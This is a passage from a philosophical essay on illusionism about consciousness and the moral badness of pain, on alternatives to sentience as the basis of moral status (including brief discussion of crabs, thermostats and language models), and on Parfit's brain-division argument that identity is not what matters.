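So the moderate probably has to accept that torture and factory farming, which we condemn at least partly because of the pain they cause, are not as bad as we thought. If she used to think that only experiences had value, she may be able to scale all their values down together, which would leave her comparisons and choices unchanged. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that she valued a severe pain at −100 and a lesser one at −50, and now values them at −40 and −20, so the severe pain is still twice as bad. But if she also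 thinks that an ancient forest is worth 60 for its own sake, she can't scale that down too, because its value never depended on anybody's feelings. She used to think that preventing the severe pain was better than saving the forest, and now she has to think the opposite.

An illusionist also has to justify the belief that pain is bad. Some believers in phenomenal consciousness say that introspection reveals the whole nature of pain, including its badness, while others say only that introspection is fairly reliable. An illusionist can hardly say either, since she thinks introspection systematically misrepresents our states. Other people's testimony doesn't help much if they learned that pain is bad by introspecting. It is also unclear how she could discover that a functional state is bad just by thinking about it, and if she needed a complete scientific description first, nobody would yet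 be justified in believing that pain is bad. Kammerer is most attracted to the idea that we know pain is bad through empathy with other people, but he worries that we can also be led to empathize with inanimate objects.

Finally, she has to explain what makes pain bad if its feel does not. A description of a brain state doesn't obviously include anything that could make it bad. A Kantian principle against treating people merely as means would condemn torture, but it doesn't apply to Zombie Piotr, because nobody is using him as a means. Kammerer thinks the most promising answer is that pain is bad because someone in pain dislikes his state or has a frustrated desire for it to end. This answer casts doubt on Consciousness Contrast, because unconscious pain may frustrate desires too. Peter Carruthers, who isn't an illusionist but explains the badness of pain in a similar way, accepts that unconscious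 and conscious pain differ less in their harm than we usually suppose. An illusionist could reply that it is worse to frustrate the kind of desire that people mistake for a phenomenal one, but she would have to explain why.

### The conservative option

A conservative illusionist rejects Phenomenal Value altogether. If phenomenal feels would not have made anything good or bad, their absence seems to leave everything as good or bad as it was. But she has to explain why the way Piotr's hour feels seems to be what makes it so bad.

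She might argue that we have misidentified what we object to. A masochist enjoys certain pains and wants them to continue, and it's doubtful that these are bad for her. So perhaps we object to Piotr's disliking the feeling and wanting it to stop. Kammerer suspects that people who find this plausible are imagining dislikes and desires that are themselves phenomenal. If we objected to functional dislike, Zombie Piotr's hour should seem exactly as bad as Piotr's, but to Kammerer it doesn't.

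Kammerer adds a case of inverted feelings. Natasha has an hour of bliss every night. Andrei also has an hour that feels exactly like hers, but during it his brain and all his functional states are exactly like Piotr's. Kammerer finds it extremely intuitive that Andrei's hour is not as bad as Piotr's, since Andrei feels nothing but bliss. I'm not sure the case is such strong evidence. In the functional sense, Andrei sincerely believes that he is in agony and is desperate for it to end, even though he feels bliss. He is so unlike anyone we have met that our intuitions about him may be worth very little.

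A conservative can instead admit that Phenomenal Value seems true and give us reasons not to trust the intuition. Kammerer considers several.

She could distrust all intuitions about value, perhaps because natural selection produced them without regard to what is really valuable. This leads back towards nihilism.

She could instead say that we are bad at judging non-phenomenal states because we can't imagine them properly. Carruthers thinks this makes us wrongly dismiss them as having no importance. But Kammerer does find Zombie Piotr's hour bad, and he still finds Piotr's much worse.

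She could also say that our intuitions about phenomenal pain come from introspection, which illusionists distrust. Kammerer replies that none of us has introspected an hour like Piotr's, and that discovering an experience is illusory doesn't change what it was an illusion of. If I hallucinate a dragon, I am wrong that there is one, but a real dragon like it would still be frightening. She could also answer that phenomenal consciousness is impossible, so it makes no sense to ask how bad it would be. She would then have to show that it is impossible, even though nearly everyone in history has believed it exists.

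Kammerer thinks the conservative's best reply is that none of us can shake off the illusion while we do the thought experiment. We know that our own pain is bad, and we can't help believing that it is phenomenal, so we conclude that it is bad because it is phenomenal. Zombie Piotr then seems to lack what makes pain bad, although according to illusionists his state is exactly the one we are in when we are in pain. If this reply is right, the intuition should fade when somebody is fully convinced of illusionism, but Kammerer doesn't find it obvious that it would. If the conservative says that nobody is ever fully convinced, it becomes unclear what it means to be an illusionist.

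Even a successful conservative may have to revise something. If most people think pain is bad because it has a phenomenal feel, she can't guarantee that the functional state is as bad as they believe pain to be. And if true beliefs have some value for their own sake, having false beliefs about our own feelings is a small loss.

In the end Kammerer leans towards the moderate option, because he thinks it would be very strange if such a radical change in our view of the mind left our view of its value unchanged. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), he defends a bolder claim, which he first made in 2022, that phenomenal consciousness probably has no significant role in ethics.

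### The moral objection

Other philosophers think that illusionism is morally disastrous. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Galen Strawson writes that if Dennett is right, "no one has ever really suffered", despite agonising diseases, slavery, torture and genocide. Strawson hopes that the view won't spread outside universities or convince a future roboticist with great power over our lives.

Balog argues that illusionists would lose more than the badness of pain. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a super-intelligent creature who knows an enormous amount about human biology but has no experiences. When Zombie-Mary sees a roadside accident, she feels no horror, sadness or even morbid curiosity. Balog thinks Zombie-Mary clearly doesn't understand why suffering is bad. On Balog's account, our moral concepts depend on concepts such as suffering and flourishing, which we understand through having experiences,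 and those experiences also allow moral judgements to motivate us. If illusionists are right, we are all in Zombie-Mary's position, so our moral concepts are illusory too. Balog thinks anyone who came to believe this would be inclined to see other people as "unfeeling, meaningless (meat)-machines lacking moral status".

This example is persuasive partly because readers picture somebody who sees a car crash and doesn't react. But Zombie-Mary is supposed to be a physical duplicate of a normal woman, so she would turn pale, run to the car, and lie awake that night thinking about the driver. Readers who imagine this may be less sure that she has no idea why the driver's injuries matter. Balog would say that such behaviour is not enough, because we cannot understand value purely in terms of functions and dispositions. Balog may be right, but the imagined lack of reaction isn't evidence for her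 view.

Balog also suggests that illusionists might come to care less about others and themselves. She cites the survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, which found that people were more reluctant to harm characters to whom they attributed more experience. The survey didn't follow anyone who had adopted illusionism. Her prediction depends on illusionists no longer thinking that other people are in pain, and illusionists say they still think this.

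### The state we cared about all along

In *Magic, Illusions, and Zombies*, a 2018 exchange of letters with Strawson, Dennett protests that he doesn't deny consciousness. He compares Strawson's fears to those of Christians who expected society to collapse if people stopped believing in immortal souls, and to Philipp Melanchthon's wish that a Christian prince would suppress Copernicus's theory. Strawson answers that a zombie would be fully conscious in Dennett's sense, although a zombie as ordinarily understood feels no more pain than the Terminator when its arm is shot off.

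In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) argues that illusionists and their critics are talking about the same thing when they talk about pain. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, but he and his opponents agreed that people had seizures and could point to the same patients. Similarly, if someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he has learned to call "pain" and dislikes very much. He calls states like this paradigm pains. Strawson thinks they have an irreducibly subjective aspect, which can't be described in terms of what the states do. Frankish disagrees, but both accept that the states occur. So illusionists can say that when we cared about pain, we cared about this state, whatever we believed about its nature.

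Frankish applies the same idea to Piotr. He imagines Piotr's hour by recalling the worst pain he has ever had, putting Piotr in that state or a worse one, and adding the thought that no functional description could capture it. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was itself a complex functional state, so he has imagined Piotr in such a state and attached a mistaken theory to it. Zombie Piotr is in the same state without the theory, and pain isn't distressing because of the philosophical problem it raises. The two hours are then trivially equally bad, and no coincidence is needed to explain why.

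He also explains why they don't seem equally bad. We imagine Piotr by recalling a real pain, but we imagine Zombie Piotr by following a description that mentions desires and judgements. The functional structure of a severe pain is very complicated, and we have only a rough idea of it. So we imagine a few large parts of it and correctly judge that those parts are not as bad as agony.

Frankish notes that this is close to the reply Kammerer considers best for a conservative, but Frankish's explanation seems to avoid two of Kammerer's objections. Someone who fully accepts illusionism still can't imagine billions of neurons in detail, so we shouldn't expect her intuition to fade. But she can imagine some of the pieces, so we should expect Zombie Piotr's hour to seem somewhat bad to her, as it does to Kammerer.

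Kammerer could object that Frankish has imagined the wrong case, because Piotr's pain is supposed to be the way it seems to him in introspection. Frankish replies that Piotr couldn't tell the difference, since he and his twin represent their own states in exactly the same way. If Piotr were directly acquainted with his pain, without any representation in between, he would be in a condition no human has ever been in, and Frankish has no idea whether it would be worse.

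Frankish adds that Kammerer left most of the functional side of pain in the story. To consider phenomenal pain by itself, we would have to imagine Piotr relaxed, thinking calmly about pleasant things, with no wish for relief and no belief that he is in pain, although the pain is excruciating. Frankish can't imagine this, and he certainly doesn't have the intuition that it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feel.

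An illusionist who accepts these arguments has good reason to say that pain is as bad as she always thought. Someone who believes in phenomenal feels will reject the arguments, because she denies that the pain Frankish recalled was purely functional. But Kammerer was challenging illusionists, and Frankish's answer seems to me the best available on their assumptions.

### Does the reason survive with the verdict?

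Frankish thinks pain is bad because of how it affects us. It seizes our attention, disturbs our thoughts, creates an overwhelming desire for relief, and leaves us helpless and afraid. In his view, these reactions are themselves the badness of pain, not just harmful consequences of something else that is bad. He thinks people in pain say "it feels bad" because they don't know what pain is. He also thinks that how we ordinarily comfort and treat them has never depended on a particular theory of why pain is bad.

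On Frankish's account, the hospital patient still needs morphine. We would probably still be motivated to help her, since she will cry as loudly and we will find it as hard to listen to. It is less clear whether we would still have the same reason to help. Suppose a man treasures a ring that he believes is gold, and a jeweller tells him it is brass. If he treasured it because his grandmother wore it, he has lost only a false belief about the metal. But if he treasured it because it was gold, he has lost his reason for treasuring it, even if he later finds another reason to keep it.

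Frankish thinks pain is like the grandmother's ring. We identified pain by encountering it, and objected to it before we had any theory of it. Balog thinks pain is more like a ring valued for its gold, with the feel as the gold. I suspect many people have never had to separate the two views. Someone who says pain is bad "because of how it feels" may mean that it is bad because of what the state is like for the person in it, whatever the state turns out to be. Frankish can then accept both her claim and her reason. But if she means that a private quality is bad apart from anything it does to her, he can agree only that pain is bad. Philosophers who find Piotr's hour much worse than his twin's seem to mean the second, at least while they are thinking about the example.

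Even the verdicts are sure to stay the same only in the clearest cases. Frankish thinks illusionism should change how we treat other animals, and he welcomes this. If consciousness is a collection of functional states that come in many forms and degrees, there is no sharp line in nature between creatures that have an inner life and creatures that don't. We would ask how we should care about a creature, given what it is sensitive to and how it reacts, instead of whether we should care about it. Most people understand Sentience Contrast as a division between two groups, so this view changes the belief considerably instead of preserving it, though the change may well be an improvement.

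### Can a moral consequence be evidence?

If an illusionist had to accept that pain is not bad, or is much less bad than we thought, this might be a reason to reject illusionism. Or the conclusion might be unwelcome without being evidence that illusionism is false.

One worry is that believing illusionism would make people crueller. Balog doesn't treat this as evidence that illusionism is false. She reports studies linking belief in the soul with helpfulness and well-being, but does not recommend that we believe in souls. She says that if illusionism were true, we would have to take the "bitter pill" for the sake of truth. Harmful effects can still be a reason to be careful about what one publishes. Frankish agrees that people should be cautious about advocating ethically troubling views, especially since the views may be wrong.

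A different argument starts from a moral premise. Pain is very bad; if illusionism were true, it would not be; so illusionism is false. Nothing is wrong with this form of argument in general. Let B be the claim that pain is as bad as we think, and let I be illusionism. Then B is evidence against I if

Pr(B | I) < Pr(B | not I).

A nihilist or moderate illusionist accepts that B is less likely if illusionism is true. A conservative who agrees with Frankish thinks B is about equally likely whether or not illusionism is true, in which case the badness of pain is no evidence for or against illusionism. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to show first that the conservative is wrong.

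She also needs to be sure of B for reasons that don't already assume that illusionism is false. Suppose a woman thinks that her neighbour poisoned her dog, and so is certain that he did something terrible. If a vet tells her that the dog died of old age, she can't answer that the neighbour's act was too terrible for the vet to be right, because she only thought it was terrible because she thought he had poisoned the dog. Kammerer raises a similar worry about pain. If introspection is our only way of knowing that pain is bad, then any reason an illusionist gives us to distrust introspection also weakens the moral premise.

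I think we can be more certain that pain is bad than that any theory of consciousness is true. But this certainty doesn't extend to the claim that pain is bad because of an irreducibly subjective quality, which is the claim that conflicts with Frankish's version of illusionism. That claim explains philosophically why pain is bad, and people who have never considered it still know that pain is bad.

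If the moral argument did work, Kammerer doubts that physicalists could escape it by retreating to weak illusionism. He thinks the most plausible physicalist theories of consciousness are versions of that view. Weak illusionists already accept that introspection is wrong about important features of pain, so they have to explain why it isn't also wrong about whether the way pain feels can make things bad.

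## What could replace sentience as the basis of moral concern?

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that even materialists such as Balog, who think that pains are both real feelings and brain states, should stop treating sentience as the basis of moral status. A creature has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake.

He complains that people use sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that separates the creatures that matter a great deal from everything else. They also use it as a "black box", relying on it without agreeing about what it is or why it is so important. Many people have treated the will of God the same way. They agreed that they had to obey it but disagreed about what it was and who could know it. This turned a hard question about what to do into a question of fact that was no easier to answer.

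### The argument from indeterminacy

Kammerer thinks any plausible materialist has to be at least a weak illusionist. His first argument builds on this claim and on earlier work by several other philosophers, and runs roughly as follows.

1. In introspection, pain seems to be something simple and non-physical. If materialism is true, nothing fits that description.
2. So "conscious" has to refer to whatever physical process best matches our introspective judgements. Suppose this is global broadcasting, in which a brain makes a piece of information available to many of its systems at once.
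3. In humans, this process has many properties. It is a kind of broadcasting, it takes place in a particular kind of neural tissue, and it supplies information to systems for language and decision-making.
4. Other animals have processes that share some of these properties and lack others.
5. Nothing about how the word came to refer to our own states determines which of the resemblances count.
6. So for many creatures there is no fact about whether they are conscious, and people can only decide what to call them.
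7. Moral status can't depend on an arbitrary decision about a word.
8. So sentience is not what gives creatures moral status.

Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, describes an experiment in which Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. The octopuses groomed the spot until they received a local anaesthetic. Afterwards they preferred chambers where they had received the anaesthetic and avoided chambers where Crook had injured them. This is good evidence that an octopus represents injury as bad. But Birch thinks that "conscious" may refer equally well to a neural property found only in mammals or to a functional property that many more animals share. The octopus lacks the first and may have the second. If he is right, even a complete account of its nervous system wouldn't tell us whether it is conscious.

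Birch distinguishes this radical indeterminacy from a milder kind that results from gradual evolution. There were presumably once animals whose cortex was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered, so any theory that ties consciousness to a layered cortex will have borderline cases. Radical indeterminacy covers birds, fish, insects and octopuses. Birch argues that this indeterminacy follows from the kind of materialism Balog defends, on which consciousness is physical but nobody could work this out from the concept of consciousness.

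The usual ways of dealing with doubt don't help if there is no fact about whether an animal is sentient. A regulator who doesn't know whether octopuses are sentient can take precautions, or multiply their possible suffering by the probability that it is real, but without such a fact there is nothing to assign a probability to. Birch looks for rules made specifically for indeterminate cases and finds all of them troubling. Treating the octopus exactly like a conscious animal, or exactly like an unconscious one, ignores how it differs from that animal.

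Dualists can avoid the argument by holding that every creature either has non-physical feelings or lacks them, whether or not we can find out which. Brian Cutter has used similar considerations to argue against materialism.

### Could moral status be indeterminate as well?

Step 7 is open to doubt. Dung points out in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* that other moral questions have borderline cases. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no obligation to give $1 million. One cent can hardly determine whether you have an obligation, so for some amounts in between, it is probably indeterminate whether you ought to give that much. Rival accounts of moral status also face borderline cases. If materialism is true, it can be indeterminate whether a creature has preferences or is rational.

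This is a good answer to mild indeterminacy. Dung accepts that radical indeterminacy would be a serious problem, but he denies that materialists are committed to it. People could pick out water as the clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C, and the word then referred to whatever chemical structure most samples shared. Similarly, he suggests, our many beliefs about what conscious creatures can do and how their minds are organised could fix the meaning of "conscious" even if introspection can't. This requires a kind of materialism that, unlike Balog's, treats "conscious" as a functional concept like "memory".

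Kammerer replies that our shared beliefs support conflicting views of what "conscious" refers to. Many people find it obvious that the population of China would not form a conscious mind if its members copied the functions of the neurons in a brain, which suggests that the word refers to something neural. Many also find it obvious that a woman would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with silicon parts that did the same jobs, which suggests that it refers to something functional. Our shared belief that there is one definite property doesn't settle which property it is. Kammerer imagines regularly meeting a man called Bob who is really two identical twins, Elias and Ernest, taking turns. His certainty that Bob is one person doesn't make the name refer to one twin instead of the other.

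Kammerer seems right that our shared beliefs don't determine which of the two properties the word "conscious" refers to, since philosophers who share those beliefs have disagreed for decades. But deciding how to use the word need not be arbitrary. If Gough is right that moral considerations help to determine what counts as pain, we could have good reasons to call the octopus conscious, such as the fact that it returns to the place where it got relief. However, those reasons would then explain why the octopus matters, and calling it conscious would add nothing to them, so this defence of the word doesn't show that sentience is the basis of moral status.

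### The argument from justification

Kammerer's second argument would apply even if scientists found a single property that all conscious creatures had and all others lacked. They would still have to explain why that property matters.

Most people are more certain that pain is bad than they are of almost any other moral claim. People can be mistaken about value, as many ancient Greeks were when they saw nothing wrong with slavery, and as Kant was when he thought that masturbation was very bad. Pain seems to be an exception because you only have to attend to it to know that it is bad. Kammerer argues that if introspection misleads us about what kind of thing pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how bad pain is, and that this is a problem for materialists as well as illusionists. His argument weakens what looked like our best reason for thinking that pain is bad, though it doesn't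 show that pain isn't bad.

Dung replies that introspection is unreliable only about some things. It makes pain seem non-physical, but it is very good at detecting whether we are in pain. He thinks the judgement that pain is bad is also reliable, because it assumes nothing about what pain is. He phrases this judgement, following Luke Muehlhauser, as "Whatever this is, this is really bad." Frankish could say the same of what he calls paradigm pains.

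One of Kammerer's three answers is that extreme confidence is fragile. For example, a single error in the Bible would undermine the belief that it is the infallible word of God, but not the belief that it contains some accurate history. Another answer is that the badness of pain seemed certain partly because we seemed to know our pains directly, with no intermediate step that could go wrong, and materialists think we don't know them that way.

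Kammerer's third answer depends on the difference between the claim he attacks and the one Dung defends. Dung defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral status or value in its own right. Kammerer attacks the claim that conscious states matter much more than similar unconscious ones, which most people rely on when they ask whether crabs are sentient. He thinks that this claim, like the belief that pain is non-physical, attributes to conscious states a property that nothing else has, so we have reason to distrust it too.

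There is also a simpler reason to side with him here. You may learn that a pain is bad by attending to it, but you can't learn this way that a similar unconscious state would be less bad, because nobody has ever attended to one. Dung's reply therefore defends the belief that pain is bad much better than it defends the belief that sentience makes a unique moral difference.

According to *Defending Sentientism*, illusionism threatens only the view that moral status requires phenomenal properties in a narrow sense, since Frankish and Dennett don't deny that people suffer. But Kammerer thinks both his arguments apply equally to quasi-phenomenal states, the physical states that illusionists say we mistake for phenomenal ones. Someone who bases moral status on these states instead still has to say which octopus states are similar enough to ours, and why the similarity matters.

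### Frustrated desires

The best-developed alternative, which Kammerer found most promising for moderate illusionists, is that pain is bad because the creature in pain wants it to stop. Carruthers needs something like this in *Sympathy and subjectivity* because he holds that a mental state feels like something only if the creature can have thoughts about that state. Cats, dogs and sheep probably can't, so on his view nothing they undergo feels like anything. He argues that we may still sympathise with them, because the most basic kind of psychological harm is a frustrated desire.

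As evidence, Carruthers cites patients who have taken certain types of morphine. Pain signals travel along two pathways, a slower one that makes us want the pain to stop and a faster one that lets us locate a sensation and tell it from others. Some types of morphine suppress only the slower one. The patients report that the sensation is unchanged but that they no longer care about it. Carruthers concludes that what had been bad for them was having a sensation they wanted to be rid of.

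A defender of sentience can answer that wanting a pain to stop has a horrible feel of its own, and that the morphine removed this. To meet this objection, Carruthers invented Phenumb, a character who has desires but no feelings of satisfaction or disappointment. Suppose Phenumb spends ten years building a boat and then watches it burn. He knows he has lost what he most wanted, but he feels no pang. Carruthers thinks we should be sorry for him anyway. In a later paper, *Suffering without Subjectivity*, he concedes that many people would resist this, and that a bare frustrated desire is an "extremely thin" harm.

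Readers who feel sorry for Phenumb may still be relying on sentience in the broad sense, because he is conscious. He sees the flames and consciously thinks that his boat has gone. Birch discusses a being of the same kind and agrees that its interests matter, but he thinks they deserve special priority because the being registers their success or failure in experience. To show that desires matter without any consciousness, we would also have to take away Phenumb's sight of the fire and his conscious thoughts. He would then be much like Zombie Piotr, whose nightly hour Kammerer finds only somewhat bad. So the case supports the view that a creature can matter without feeling good or bad, but it does little to show that a creature can matter without being conscious.

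### Aversions and physical processes

A simpler proposal bases moral concern on any functional state of attraction or aversion. A creature has an aversion if it represents something as bad in a way that guides what it does. It doesn't need feelings, or beliefs about whether it has got what it wants. Such states apparently occur in us without consciousness. Birch mentions evidence from Pessiglione and colleagues that larger sums of money motivate people more than smaller ones even when people see the amounts only subliminally. Birch doesn't think unconscious states like these could give a creature the special moral priority he attributes to conscious ones. He points out that a program that learns from reward also represents value, and that we don't intuitively think its interests matter.

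In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik suggests looking at everything that happens in the physical world and valuing or disvaluing different processes to different degrees, rather than searching for one property that matters. He compares a human and an insect to a racing car and a toy car, which differ greatly in size and ability but share some parts and functions. He accepts that people project these degrees of value onto the world, as he thinks they do with all moral values, but he still thinks some valuations are better informed than others. For example, a humanoid doll that blinks may look more conscious than a fruit fly, but the fly has 100,000 neurons and can do vastly more.

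### Four cases

The three proposals give different answers about whether something bad is happening to each of the following.

| Case | Frustrated desires | Aversions | Physical processes by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient under anaesthesia | Probably not | Perhaps | Slightly |
| An injured crab | Probably | Yes | Yes, to a degree |
| A thermostat in a cold room | Not on a demanding definition | Not on a demanding definition | At most a trace |
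| A language model that writes "I'm in pain" | Unclear | Unclear | To some unknown degree |

Most people think nothing bad is happening to a patient during an operation if the anaesthetic works. Carruthers can agree, because he counts a frustrated desire as a psychological harm only if the creature believes it hasn't got what it wants, and the patient currently believes nothing about the operation. But if a drunk surgeon kills him, he will never learn that his plans have failed. To count the failure of his plans as a harm to him, we would have to include frustrated desires he doesn't know about. Then we might also have to include any unconscious pain he has during a successful operation, if he wanted to have none.

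If the anaesthetic leaves some unconscious pain in place, anyone who counts aversions will have to take it seriously. Tomasik would welcome this conclusion, because he thinks that the parts of our brains that produce speech have little access to what the other parts are doing, and that a physical description might reveal processes that had "suffered" in silence. Many readers will count this against his view, because they value the anaesthetic for removing the feeling.

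Crabs show why the alternatives to sentience are attractive. Birch reports evidence for crabs and their relatives of the same general type as the octopus experiment. Someone who relies on sentience must still ask whether the crab feels anything. On the other proposals, evidence that the crab represents an injury as bad, or will act to get relief, is already evidence of something that matters. The crab may not believe that its desire has failed, so a strict follower of Carruthers needs to show that it at least registers that the injury is still there.

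If moral concern is based on desires, its scope depends on how we define a desire. Suppose a desire is any state that makes a system act until some condition holds. A thermostat in a room colder than its setting then desires a warmer room, which almost nobody will accept. We can exclude the thermostat by requiring more, such as an ability to learn or to give up one goal for another, but then we have to say why those abilities matter.

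Tomasik doesn't have to draw a line between things that matter morally and things that don't, but he does have to compare how much they matter. If, for example, a cold thermostat matters a billionth as much as an injured crab, then a billion cold thermostats matter as much as the crab, unless he also holds that trivial things never add up to something important. He can't derive this figure from physics.

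Language models are the hardest case. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. If Kammerer's first argument is right, whether they are sentient may not be a fact that anyone could discover. A model might broadcast information much as a human brain does but have no neurons. It would then have one of the two properties that "conscious" might refer to and lack the other.

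If we look for desires instead, the model's words are poor evidence. It has learned from text in which people describe their pains and wishes, so it could write "I don't want to be switched off" whether or not anything in it works like a desire. Researchers could try removing all talk of feelings from a model's training text, but this would be extremely difficult. It is more promising to test the model as researchers test the crab, by checking whether some lasting internal state steers its choices across different tasks and whether it will give something up to get what that state represents as good. Tomasik's doll is a reminder that a fluent model may have much less going on inside than its conversation suggests, and that a silent program may have more going on than its silence suggests.

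Developers train many models partly by rewarding them, so some may contain representations of value. Whether that is enough for moral concern depends on whether Phenumb's failure is bad for him in itself, which his case left open. Someone who is sorry for him only because he sees his boat burn has no reason yet to be sorry for a model that registers failure without experiencing anything. But if the failure itself is bad for him, there is reason to be sorry for the model too, provided it really wants things. If it does, people will also have to decide how to count its copies.

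### Is desire on firmer ground than sentience?

Kammerer thinks that neither of his arguments applies to desires. We can define a desire by what it does, without relying on introspection, and then find out whether a creature has a state that does those things. If our concept of desire also makes no reference to feelings, doubts about introspection give us no reason to distrust whatever grounds we have for thinking that desires matter.

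The thermostat example weakens the first half of this argument. There is a fact about whether a crab satisfies any given precise definition of desire, but ordinary usage doesn't select one of the many possible definitions. The same is true of consciousness. If we stipulated that "conscious" meant "globally broadcast", there would usually be a fact about whether a crab was conscious too. Kammerer answers that this stipulation would change the subject, because the ordinary concept of consciousness comes from introspection, while the ordinary concept of desire is already functional. This gives desire some advantage, but a crab or a language model could still have states that do half of what human desires do.

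The second half faces a similar difficulty. Our own desires seem important to us partly because of how it feels to have them, to satisfy them and to be disappointed. If a psychologist convinced you that you had an unconscious desire to be a dentist, which had slightly influenced your choice of magazines, you probably wouldn't think it was bad for you that you had never become one. If we care about desires mainly when they are conscious, removing feeling from the concept may also remove our reason for caring. Kammerer can reply that when a creature wants something, that thing starts to matter to it, and that this is a reason to care which doesn't mention feelings. The reply is good if "matter to it" has a purely functional meaning, but many people who find it convincing may be imagining a creature that feels.

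### Three lessons for an ethics without sentience

Kammerer draws three lessons, mostly with animals in mind. The first is that ethics can survive without sentience. We can still think that torture is wrong and that a lobster has moral status, and explain both by what people and lobsters want, or by a Kantian theory based on reasons.

The second is that we shouldn't look for another single property to settle which creatures matter morally. Even if there is a fact about whether a creature has any desires, a yes-or-no answer would leave out most of what scientists learn about its mind. On some views bacteria have the most basic kind of desire, since they respond to things as good or bad for them. Humans can want something to flourish in its own way and also want to go on wanting this, which Harry Frankfurt called caring. Kammerer thinks there are many kinds and degrees of wanting in between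 and that the differences matter morally, so he wants moral concepts that we can refine as we learn more. This brings him closer to Tomasik, although he doesn't go as far as extending moral concern to simple physics.

Third, some moral reasoning will change. Carruthers has written that people who feel obliged to protect animals, for whatever reason, can keep their views. Kammerer objects that many people felt obliged because they knew from their own case how bad pain is and assumed it was just as bad for the animal. His argument from justification weakens that reason, so they can't keep relying on it once they stop talking about sentience.

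He suspects that sentience came to seem so important because it was the last place left to locate value. People first thought that a cool drink was good in itself and a predator bad in itself. Later they decided that such values couldn't be out in the world, and moved them into experiences of pleasure and pain, much as they moved colours into the mind after Galileo. If materialists are right that experiences aren't as they seem either, then experiences may not have value in the way we supposed. A woman who gave up eating crab because she thought crabs feel pain can still refuse it because they want to escape from the pot. But she should ask whether that reason would have convinced her if she had never imagined the wanting as something the crab feels.

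## If identity is not what matters, why care about one's own future?

Someone who has decided which states are bad still has to decide whether it matters whose they are. Suppose the patient in room 4 reads in the neurologist's account that one of the two women with broken wrists will be in pain tonight. She may be sorry whichever woman it is, but she will badly want to know whether it is her. Most people think this extra concern is justified because the pain would be hers, but Parfit thought this can't be what justifies it.

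### A brain in two halves

According to Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), an imaginary case drew Parfit into philosophy. In real operations to treat epilepsy, surgeons had cut the connection between the hemispheres of some patients' brains. Each patient seemed to have two separate streams of thoughts and experiences, neither of which included awareness of the other. David Wiggins, whose book Parfit was reading, imagined surgeons going further and transplanting each half of one brain into a different empty skull.

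In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that an accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. Two men, Lefty and Righty, wake up. Each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character. Parfit doubts surgeons will ever be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but he thinks this is only a technical obstacle. The strangest part of the story is that one stream of consciousness becomes two, and this seems to have happened already in real life.

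Parfit uses the case to ask what matters in survival, meaning what gives a person reason for special concern about someone in the future. His argument runs as follows.

1. If surgeons moved Parfit's whole brain into a new body, he would survive.
2. People have survived strokes and injuries that put half of the brain out of action.
3. So if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, Parfit would survive, and his relation to the man who woke up would contain everything that matters.
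4. His relation to that man would be the same in itself if the other transplant also succeeded. A second success can't turn the first into a failure.
5. If both succeed, there are two men. Parfit can't be identical to both, because they are not identical to each other, and nothing could make him one of them rather than the other. So he is neither.
6. So his relation to each man contains what matters, although neither man is Parfit. Identity is not what matters.

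Parfit's name for what does matter is relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause.

### Is half a brain enough?

Animalists can reject the first step, because they think a man who receives someone else's brain has only acquired a new organ. Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* offers a different case for people who think a person lasts exactly as long as his body. Suppose Parfit is partly paralysed, his twin brother is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's body. People who hold this view and also think identity is what matters should tell him to refuse, because on their view the man who woke up would be his brother, wrongly convinced that he was Parfit. But that man would have Parfit's brain, memories and plans, and he would be able to walk. People who would tell Parfit to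 accept already think something other than identity matters, so they don't need the rest of the argument.

Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton and one of Parfit's main critics, distrusts what people say about cases like these. In The ORB's *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*, he argues that we apply words using rough generalisations, such as "birds can fly", that work in ordinary cases. A person's body and mind ordinarily continue together, so a strong opinion about who wakes up when they separate is poor evidence about what we are.

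Parfit partly agrees. He told Cogito that imaginary cases can't establish the correct criterion of identity. He compares his own use of them to an artificial experiment that separates two factors that normally occur together, to find out which one causes an effect. He thinks it is unreasonable to accept that identity doesn't matter when a brain divides but insist that it matters the rest of the time. His comparison is fair only if, in strange conditions, our judgements about what matters are more reliable than our judgements about who is who. They may be, since we can at least ask what Lefty would lack, but Johnston has no reason to grant this assumption.

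### Can a second success be a failure?

To defend the fourth step, Parfit writes PI for personal identity, R for relation R, and U for the fact that R holds between the original person and only one future person. Then

PI = R + U.

Nearly everyone thinks that personal identity matters a great deal. If psychological connectedness and continuity with a future person would keep most of their value even when they held with more than one future person, then most of the value of personal identity comes from them.

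Suppose the two transplants take place in different wings of a hospital, and the surgeon who is meant to produce Righty drops his half of the brain and destroys it. Parfit then wakes up as Lefty. If both transplants had succeeded, Parfit would have ceased to exist. So if identity is what matters, the surgeon's mistake saved Parfit's life, and Lefty's doctors would have to find out what happened in the other wing to know whether their own patient had survived.

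Someone could object that the value of a thing often depends on what happens elsewhere. A winning lottery ticket is worth less if a stranger has the same numbers, although the ticket itself hasn't changed. Parfit accepts that U can make a small difference. Lefty and Righty might both want to finish the book the original man was writing, and the woman he loves couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and together they would have twice as many years to live as he had. Unlike a second lottery winner, who takes half the jackpot, Righty takes no years from Lefty by waking up. These considerations might make division somewhat worse or somewhat better than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death.

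Parfit also draws an analogy with an imaginary community where children are always born as twins, and a child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage from growing up alone. Parents there think it is very important for every child to have a twin. When the first triplets are born, none of them has a twin, but only because each has two siblings, so the parents would be silly to grieve about it.

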